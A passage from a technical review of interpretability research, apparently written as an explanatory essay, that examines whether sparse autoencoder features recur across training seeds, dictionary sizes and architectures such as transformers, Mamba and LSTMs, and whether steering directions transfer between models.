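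In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small. On average, 35 to 44 entries were active for each token.

### Matching two dictionaries

An autoencoder has its own seed, which sets its starting weights, so researchers can retrain it with a different seed on exactly the same activations. This is a much easier test than retraining the network, and any disagreement between runs must come from the autoencoder.

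Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test. The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so they first had to pair the entries of one dictionary with those of the other. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. Chance matches aren't a concern at that threshold, because in 768 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would have a cosine of only about 0.14.

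Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the small language model Pythia-160M had 42% of their entries in common. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries had 30% in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The share of common entries was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

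Entries without a partner can still be interpretable. One responded to definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, and an automatic test rated that description at 0.91 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder's dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who had trained only that other autoencoder would not have known that anything was missing.

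The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many copies of several types, each with 16,384 entries, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
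|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. This tradeoff is awkward because researchers want a list of abstractions that is both repeatable and complete.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a much lower figure, with only 1.1% to 3.9% of entries matching between seeds. They were studying how features change when a language model is pruned, which means setting a share of its weights to zero to save memory. They counted two entries as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine was at least 0.7, and described this as the most conservative of their three measures. But Paulo and Belrose used the same threshold, and they compared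 both encoder rows and decoder directions, while Borobia's group compared only decoder directions. The matching rule is therefore unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Training data is a more likely explanation. Borobia's autoencoders were trained on 1.5 million tokens, each repeated about 27 to 55 times, while Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders were trained on 8 billion. Even on unpruned models, Borobia's left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained. The models, layers and dictionary sizes also differed, and some of the models had been so heavily pruned that they could barely predict text. The two percentages measure different things, and the lower one doesn't show that agreement between seeds is close to zero in well-trained dictionaries.

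Borobia and colleagues also compared dictionaries from the original and lightly pruned models, and matched 50% to 80% of their entries. They took this as evidence that features survive pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from the same random directions, part of the match may come from that shared start. The shared start could also help explain their most surprising result, that rarely active entries survived best, because training has fewer chances to move them. Paulo and Belrose raised the same worry about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from one seed.

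### What the unstable entries contain

To find out which entries disappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on the same data in the same order. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Gerasimov's group found that deleting stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than deleting unstable ones. This held even though the group deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries were active less than half as often.

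Stable and unstable entries also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable entries and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable entries and 32.0% of those of stable ones. Unstable entries tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 could tell from the descriptions alone which kind an entry was, with 88% accuracy. This favors the natural abstraction hypothesis, since stable entries more often have a meaning beyond spelling. However, the results come from one small language model, and stability was judged by only one method.

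Gerasimov's group also found that the directions of the unstable entries changed individually from run to run, but together occupied roughly the same region of the activation space. This overlap is weak evidence of reproducibility, because the region's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the layer's width, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a set of evenly spread directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary did about as well on the others, which is better evidence. The unstable entries therefore seem to reflect something reproducible that each run divides up differently.

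### Do matched entries have the same effect?

Two entries can have nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared the effects of removing matched entries in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one entry's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in its output, then did the same with the matching entry from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

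| Network and layer | Entries | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second autoencoder had random directions. So the passes reflect something both autoencoders learned, but a good match in direction doesn't guarantee a pass.

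A little algebra shows why. At the layer itself, an entry contributes its score times its direction. The squared difference between two entries' contributions, divided by the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of scores across all inputs, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Suppose two entries have almost the same direction (c = 0.95) and equal strength (r = 1), but are active on somewhat different parts of the images (ρ = 0.7). The error is then 0.67, well above the 0.25 that Li's tolerance allows. Whatever r is, the error can't be less than 1 − (cρ)², so cρ has to be at least 0.87. Two entries that barely reach the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 therefore can't make the same contribution, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. The seed studies that use this threshold are counting relatives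 as well as duplicates.

Li introduced this layer-level error after seeing the main results, but the error also predicted the outcome well on new images and new entries. It can't fully replace running the network, because for one pair the contributions at the layer agreed but the effects on the output did not, and this held on a separate set of images.

Li also checked whether several entries together could replace one that had no good match, by fitting a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's entries to that entry's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and the sum gave a good match for at most 11 of them. This does not contradict Gerasimov's result. One might expect the sums to do better if unstable entries were just rotated versions of one another, but an entry includes a rule for when to be active as well as a direction. Two dictionaries can therefore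 cover the same region and still divide the inputs so differently that no fixed sum of entries from one reproduces an entry from the other.

Li's autoencoders used a ReLU with a penalty, the same type that was highly stable on GPT-2. At layer 6 of DINOv2, only 20% of the matches had both cosines above 0.7. This may be partly because he trained them on only 4,000 images, but we can't assume that autoencoders of this type will be as stable on other models as they were on GPT-2.

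### Why an entry may not come back

An entry may fail to recur because the network has no such unit, because the method can't isolate a unit that does exist, or because the method imposes its own structure on what it finds. All the percentages so far combine these three causes.

A network with random weights is the clearest case of one with no learned abstractions to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, they found almost no stable entries. Automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that an entry reflects anything the network learned. Recurrence across seeds is a more discriminating test, and checking it takes little compute.

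An autoencoder may also report a unit that the trained network doesn't have. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds can therefore find different directions without either being wrong. The unit here is the circle, and an autoencoder that reports single directions will break it into pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to recover such a shape. One is to find a group of directions whose combinations contain it, as a sparse autoencoder can, and the other is to place landmark points along it.

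Autoencoders sometimes miss units that exist. Gerasimov's group built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed. The autoencoders recovered the plane but not the individual features in it, as happened with the unstable entries in GPT-2.

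In both the circle and the artificial data, a region recurs while the directions within it vary, but only the artificial data has particular directions to find. Dictionaries alone can't show which case describes GPT-2. That would require testing whether later layers respond to some directions in the region differently from others.

Some of the instability comes from too little training. As Gerasimov's group increased the training data from 10 million tokens, the share of unstable entries on GPT-2 fell, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss function, which has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Training runs with different seeds then end in different optima, and more data doesn't necessarily move them out.

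### How the method shapes what it finds

A sparsity rule can create unnecessary dictionary entries. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have one entry for each colour and shape, six in all, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, and describe the blue square more sparsely, with only one.

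The loss rewards an autoencoder for merging features that the network keeps separate, as long as the autoencoder has entries to spare. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Using both adds 2λ to the penalty. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 gives the same reconstruction with strength √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Under a TopK rule, merging the two frees one of the k places for another entry.

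To see how often this happens, Leask's group trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German, and words that begin with a capital E. When the group gave GPT-4o-mini a set of these components and asked which of five entries they came from, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so much of each entry wasn't a sum of these simpler components.

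Small dictionaries have the opposite defect of leaving things out. Leask's group compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries on GPT-2 and found 657 entries in the larger one with no close match in the smaller. One of these entries responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, reconstruction worsened about twice as much with the smaller dictionary as with the larger one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require such a list. People have the concepts *animal*, *dog* and *spaniel* at once, and *Einstein* is a good concept although it has parts. It would count against the hypothesis if different learners had different sets of levels to choose from, but this experiment doesn't test whether they do.

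A more practical problem is that an entry for a concept can miss some instances of it. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which an entry for words that begin with L could fail to activate on "lion" because a separate entry for "lion" activated instead. An entry for dogs might fail to activate on spaniels in the same way. A researcher could confirm that the entry responds only to dogs, then build a safety check on it that misses spaniels.

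Hindupur and colleagues showed that the encoder also has built-in assumptions. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, an entry is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network arranges animals along a line by size, with mice at one end, dogs in the middle and horses at the other. Any boundary that puts the dogs on the active side also puts the mice or the horses there, so no single entry can pick out only the dogs, however clearly the network separates them.

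Hindupur's group confirmed this on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when an entry is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK makes a different assumption, allowing the same number of active entries, k, for every input, so it can't use more of them for a complicated concept than for a simple one. On clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, it reconstructed each one well only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension.

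The group then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, in which each entry responds to inputs near a learned point. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. On DINOv2's representation of photographs from ten categories, it had a perfect entry for some categories, including English springer spaniels. SpaDE also makes assumptions, mainly that distance separates concepts, and its designers don't claim it is best in general. But it found entries that the standard types had missed in the same activations, so a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence of its absence from the network. Locatello and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about learning the causes behind photographs, where success also depended on a preference that suited the data.

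Built-in assumptions can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions may not be the network's own features. Li mentions a similar dispute over archetypal autoencoders, which tie their directions to the data to make them repeatable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this repeatability to the starting weights and to how researchers had measured it.

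Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce the instability without changing the autoencoder's rules. They pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, with far fewer unstable entries. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and it keeps any mistakes that all the runs share. For example, if every run merges "blue" and "square" into one entry, the new dictionary keeps the merged entry.

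### One dictionary for several networks

All of these studies retrain the autoencoder on a single network. Matching the entries of dictionaries trained separately on two networks would miss some of the features the networks share, because the dictionaries are unstable. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one dictionary on three image networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

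Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of entries. At every step, the procedure picks one network at random and encodes its activations for a batch of photographs. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own network's activations from that one set of scores. The loss is the sum of their errors:

Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Here Z contains the scores, A⁽ʲ⁾ the activations of network j, and D⁽ʲ⁾ its decoder directions. If entry 40 is active for dogs in DINOv2, its score has to help rebuild the other two networks' activations for the same photographs.

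Thasarathan and colleagues report many shared entries, including ones for colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces in a crowd. Entries active across all three networks tended to be more important for reconstruction. DINOv2 had some features that the others lacked. Some shared entries never appeared in dictionaries trained on one network at a time, which could mean that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses, or that it creates the agreement itself.

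It could easily do the latter. Suppose network A has a feature for collars and network B has one for dogs, and neither has the other's. Dogs appear in 90% of the photographs with a collar and 10% of those without. The best B decoder for A's collar entry is then B's dog direction multiplied by the difference, 0.8, because this gives a lower error than leaving the direction out. B's encoder can do no better than activate the same entry for dogs. The dictionary now has a "shared" entry that means a collar in one network and a dog in the other. Smith and colleagues found the same confusion when they stitched a network that recognised colours into one that recognised digits.

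The loss also favours shared entries over private ones. An entry that removes one unit of error in each of three networks reduces the total error by three units, while one that removes two units in a single network reduces it by only two. When the number of active entries per input is fixed, choosing the shared entry therefore lowers the loss more, even though the private entry removes more error in its own network. A private feature of B is even less likely to be captured when the scores come from A, because A's activations may contain no information about it.

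Crosscoders are a related kind of joint dictionary, which researchers have mainly used to compare a model before and after further training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes one with 73,728 entries, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and of its chat version. Each entry starts with the same weights for both models. This is reasonable because the chat model is a modified copy of the other, but it means that any difference between an entry's two sets of weights has to arise during training.

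Thasarathan's group has a tool that could expose a false match by generating, for each network, an image that activates a given entry as strongly as possible. In the example above, A's image should show a collar and B's a dog. Testing both networks on photographs of dogs without collars, and of collars on a shop shelf, would distinguish the two concepts more directly. Li's test could go further if it were extended to joint dictionaries. Researchers could then remove the entry from each network in turn and check whether both lose the ability to recognise the same thing.

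## Does a different architecture learn different abstractions?

The ideal experiment would train several architectures on the same data, with the same objective and amount of compute. It would also train each architecture from several random seeds. If a transformer and a recurrent network share 60% of their features, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to architecture until we know whether two transformers share 90% or 62%. Networks trained with equal compute can still differ in accuracy, so it would help to compare them at equal accuracy too. Otherwise a network could seem to lack a concept because of its architecture when it has only learned less overall.

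Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, come closest to testing this, because they trained four architectures on the same text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had less control because they compared existing models, but they used a retrained copy as a baseline. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four models that differ in data, size and fine-tuning as well as architecture. Research on transferring directions between models mostly compares transformers with each other.

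### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with each new token instead of looking back at every earlier one. Wang's group compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model that has 130 million parameters. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset.

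Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 entries on each layer of the Pythia and Mamba models, then ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia entry, they found the Mamba entry whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They repeated the matching with two replacements for Mamba: a Pythia model trained from another seed, and new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

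| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' seed | 0.81 |
| The transformer's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 arises because autoencoders differ even when trained on the same network. Retraining the transformer lowers the average by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's entries had about as good a match in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia. Wang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer. When they compared individual neurons instead of autoencoder entries, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

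The 0.02 figure is probably a little too small. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia entry had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia. A larger pool can raise the best correlation but not lower it, though the advantage is limited because neighbouring layers contain similar features.

A bigger concern is that the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Two models with the same tokenizer receive the same tokens as input, so we would expect both to have features for them. Entries that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations, typically between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of these pairs, both entries responded to the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. Complex entries also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the finding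 that architecture has a small effect still stands. But it is better evidence about features for words, such as "dog", than about features for the concepts those words refer to.

Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. For example, the best match for a feature from Pythia's fourth layer was usually near Mamba's eighth.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a more dramatic result, that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features align with a feature in the smaller Pythia-70m. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. Every feature's best match scored between 0.23 and 0.41. They set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing this range, and they did not measure how high the best matches would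 score by chance.

If two entries are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about 52% of the tokens where the other is. Unrelated entries could score that high if they were active often enough. For example, two that are each active on a random half of all tokens would score 0.33. It's also odd that nearly every entry scored between 0.35 and 0.41, since more than 30% of the entries in Wang's study had an almost perfect match.

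Nagaraj and colleagues describe an entry in their Mamba dictionary that responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while the matching Pythia entry responded only to the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to lump such things together. But their Mamba dictionary had 12,288 entries, compared with 32,768 for Pythia, and a smaller dictionary would tend to merge features in any architecture.

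### Completing a repeated phrase

If a story mentions Captain Brown and the word "Captain" appears again a page later, "Brown" is a good guess for the next word. Transformers commonly make this guess with an induction circuit, which needs two attention heads. At the first "Brown", one head copies in information about the previous word, "Captain". When "Captain" appears again, the other head uses that information to find the earlier "Brown" and raises the probability that "Brown" comes next.

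Mamba has no attention heads, but it can do the same task. Each layer has a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens before it, and a state that carries information over longer distances. To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from an altered text (one about Captain Green, say) and measured how much the score for "Brown" fell. The state in layer 17 mattered most. The convolution combined "Captain" and "Brown" at the word after "Brown" and passed the result into that state.

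Wang's group concluded that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, which joins each word to the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up later. They saw signs of the one-word delay in another task but couldn't explain it. The shared method is some evidence of convergence, because a network could also solve the problem by finding the earlier "Captain" and moving one position forward. But this evidence comes from only one circuit in one small Mamba model, and the group didn't measure how similar the circuits are. As with the clock-adding networks, whether the two models share a solution depends on how detailed the description is.

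### Experts and neurons

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large block of neurons in a transformer layer with several smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in these models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary "dense" transformers. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds the same tendency in toy models trained on artificial data, but leaves open whether it extends to large language models.

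This architecture therefore seems to change how features are spread over neurons, but the features themselves may be the same. A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models, could compare the features directly. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes a version for this purpose, with some entries reserved for shared features. In the design it builds on, these entries have a smaller sparsity penalty than the others. This favors finding shared features, so researchers would have to check that the smaller penalty hadn't created the apparent agreement between the models.

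### The last digit of a number

Numbers are a better-controlled case. Fu and colleagues used a tokenizer in which each number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding, or input vector. They put the 1,000 embeddings in numerical order and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

They found strong peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, alternatives such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn a vector for each word without a deep network. A simple count of how often each number appears in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people like round numbers. The shared pattern could therefore come from word frequencies alone, which makes it weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears.

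To see whether the models had learned anything more useful, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after dividing by 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is its last digit. They proved that a probe based on the differences between group averages can work only if there is some repeating pattern, but that it can fail even when the pattern is strong.

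Suppose, for example, that a network represents each number by a single value, its last digit plus c times the remaining digits. The value for 347 is 7 + 34c. If c is 0.001, all the numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can pick them out. If c is 6, the numbers 7 and 11 have the same value, and those that end in 7 are scattered among the others, so a linear probe does barely better than guessing. In both cases, though, the average for numbers that end in 7 is exactly 1 higher than for those that end in 6. The strength of the pattern at an interval of 10 depends only on these averages, so it is also the same.

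Fu's group then trained four kinds of network on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text: a transformer, two modern recurrent designs called Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and an LSTM, which is an older recurrent design. The first three each had nearly 320 million parameters. The table gives the probes' scores on the last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimisers.

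| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

All four architectures had the repeating patterns, and they were stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer. Recurrence can't explain the LSTM's failure, because the other two recurrent networks did well. Among the three successful architectures, the ranking depended on the optimiser. Changing the optimiser moved the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the three under either optimiser.

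The LSTM was also smaller, with 101 million parameters outside its embeddings compared with about 185 million in the others. Fu and colleagues argue that size wasn't the problem, because an LSTM with 4 layers did no better or worse than one with 12, but that comparison only made the network smaller. A better test was to add residual connections, which let information bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output. This raised the LSTM's score from about 0 to 39 on the last digit and to 85 on odd and even numbers. How the layers are connected clearly matters, but residual connections also tend to make deep networks easier to train. The plain LSTM might have learned less about numbers because it had learned less about text in general.

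A score of zero also doesn't mean that the LSTM lacked the information, because each number has its own embedding and a lookup table could recover the last digit perfectly. The natural latent theorem is about information in this sense, so it would apply equally to the LSTM and the transformer. The two models differ in how easily a simple probe, or the rest of the network, can use the information. These probes read only the embeddings, so they would not detect the last digit if later layers of the LSTM worked it out.

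Fu's group also changed the training text to find out how the transformer had learned digits that probes could read. Replacing every number with one drawn at random according to overall frequency left the peaks intact but reduced the probes' accuracy to chance. Replacing the numbers in one text with a run of numbers from another lowered the score on the last digit from 85.4 to 28.8. Preventing numbers from interacting with each other lowered it to 45.0, and limiting each token's context to one neighbour lowered it to 40.6. The transformer therefore learned from the words around each number, other numbers nearby and the wider context.

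Even the successful transformer scored near zero on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. Divisibility by 3 is as much a fact about numbers as divisibility by 5, but only divisibility by 5 can be read from the last digit. The networks converged on properties that matter in decimal notation and in how people use it, not on arithmetic in general.

This is clearer in transformers trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits. To add 600 and 700 within a group, the network has to write 300 and carry 1, so each group wraps around at 1,000. With either optimiser, probes then recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums stayed below 1,000, nothing wrapped around, and the patterns varied with the seed and the optimiser. In base 15, the recoverable remainders were those for division by 3, 5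 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than guessing. Fu's group attributes this to the fact that 16 isn't a product of smaller numbers that share no divisor except 1.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Neurons in the early layers of a convolutional network respond only to small patches of an image, whereas a vision transformer can combine distant patches from its first layer. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) explains that attention can work as a convolution but isn't limited to that.

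*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that representations at different layers were much more alike in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to attention, which gathers information from the whole image in early layers, and to residual connections, which carry features from early layers to late ones. So the layer at which a network represents something may depend on architecture more in vision than it did for Pythia and Mamba. That would make sense, because Pythia and Mamba both have residual connections and can combine distant tokens at every layer.

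Networks can differ layer by layer and still share some units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for units shared by several vision models, including one that generates images (the generator). The method compares where units are active in each of 1,600 generated images. Two units match if each is among the other's five closest by this comparison, and a unit in the generator counts as a Rosetta neuron if it has a match in every other model. These units respond to things such as edges and faces, and researchers can use them to help the generator reproduce a sketch or cartoon.

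Some units would pass the two-way test by chance. If the similarities between two networks were random, we'd expect about 5 × 5 = 25 matching pairs, however many units the networks had. Requiring a match in several networks removes most of these. If the generator has 5,000 units and each must match a unit in both of two other networks, we'd expect only about 0.1 generator units to pass by chance. A set of Rosetta neurons from many models is therefore good evidence that some units recur, but the search leaves out units without a match.

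*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives more recent examples, at several model sizes, in image generators and in networks trained to match images with text. It also shows neurons that match across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 language models. But all its examples, including those from image models, come from transformers. The 162 vision networks that Mahner's group compared varied in architecture, but also in objective and training data, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

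### Moving an activation from one model to another

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one language model could use another's activations, which goes further than comparing their representations. The study, which first appeared in August 2026 and was revised in November, used four transformers: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. FLAN-T5's encoder can use the text on both sides of each token, while the other three models can use only the text before it.

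For four pairs of models, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to turn one model's middle-layer activations for a question into the other's activations for the same question. He then tested on 20 new questions whether each translated activation was closest to the other model's activation for the same question, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. It was closest 45% to 50% of the time for the three pairs in which both models process each word without access to later words, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5.

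In the next experiment, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted a translated activation into the target model after the prompt "Answer:" and let the model write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the model's representation of its own output was closer to the original question than to the other 19. For comparison, Cárdenas Piepereit also inserted the activation for a different question.

| Source and target | Right activation inserted | Wrong activation inserted |
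|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Even the successful transfers preserved meaning only loosely. When Phi-3 received the activation for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals. Something about counting parts seems to have carried over, but the bicycle did not.

Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but these results don't show that. All three pairs in the table use the same broad kind of transformer, and he had already dropped FLAN-T5, the one model with a different kind of attention. Mistral was the target in both failures. It was the largest model and, unlike Phi-3, hadn't been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it may have responded differently to a bare "Answer:". The chosen layer may also have suited it less well. Its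 weights were stored at reduced precision, which could have had some effect, although Phi-3's were too. FLAN-T5's failure also has several possible causes, because it differs from the other models in training data and objective as well as attention.

The one positive result is also fragile, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The statistical test treats the trials as independent, but they used only ten questions, three times each. If the 7 successes came from just three questions, the evidence would be about as strong as three coin flips that all landed the same way.

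Comparing the models' representations gave mixed results. CKA was higher among the three backward-looking models (0.16 to 0.42) than between any of them and FLAN-T5 (0.11 at most), but the nearest-neighbour score didn't clearly separate the two groups. CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 fell from about 0.81 before training to about 0.01 after it. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this drop to a few very large activations that distort CKA in trained models. If that's right, the same distortion could explain FLAN-T5's low CKA with the other models.

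### Carrying steering directions across models

Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations to push its output towards a concept. For example, adding an "elephant" direction should make a language model more likely to mention elephants. If a direction from one model has the same effect in another after a simple translation, both models must be able to use a similar direction.

The first successes came from models in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score possible next tokens, then uses it to transfer directions from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter version. Most of these directions had similar effects in the larger model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes directions that change the language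 of a reply in a small Gemma 2 model and transfers them to a larger one. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using such maps to steer large models with directions found in small ones.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models from different families. They computed a direction for each word that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. If u is the vector the model uses to score the word at the end, the direction at an earlier layer is

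v = Jᵀu

where J records how much each value in the last layer changes, on average, when a value in the earlier layer changes slightly. This captures what an activation does to the output, whereas most similarity scores compare how activations respond to inputs.

Across 23 language models from five families, the debiased CKA between these word directions rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The scoring vectors alone reached 0.64, so the agreement didn't come only from the end of the network. Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions mapped with the best linear map. A linear map can also stretch the space, which Roeder's theorem allows even between models with identical predictions, but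 stretching added little to the steering effect here.

They also found that a rotation could link language models to 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without any text. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 other categories. When carried into an image classifier, a language model's direction for one of these categories raised that category's score above almost all others. Carrying directions from the image classifiers to the language models also worked. This is impressive evidence that concepts can have a similar arrangement in models of text and images. But every model was a transformer, and people chose the image categories, so the result can't show whether another architecture would arrive at the same arrangement or whether networks would find those categories on their own.

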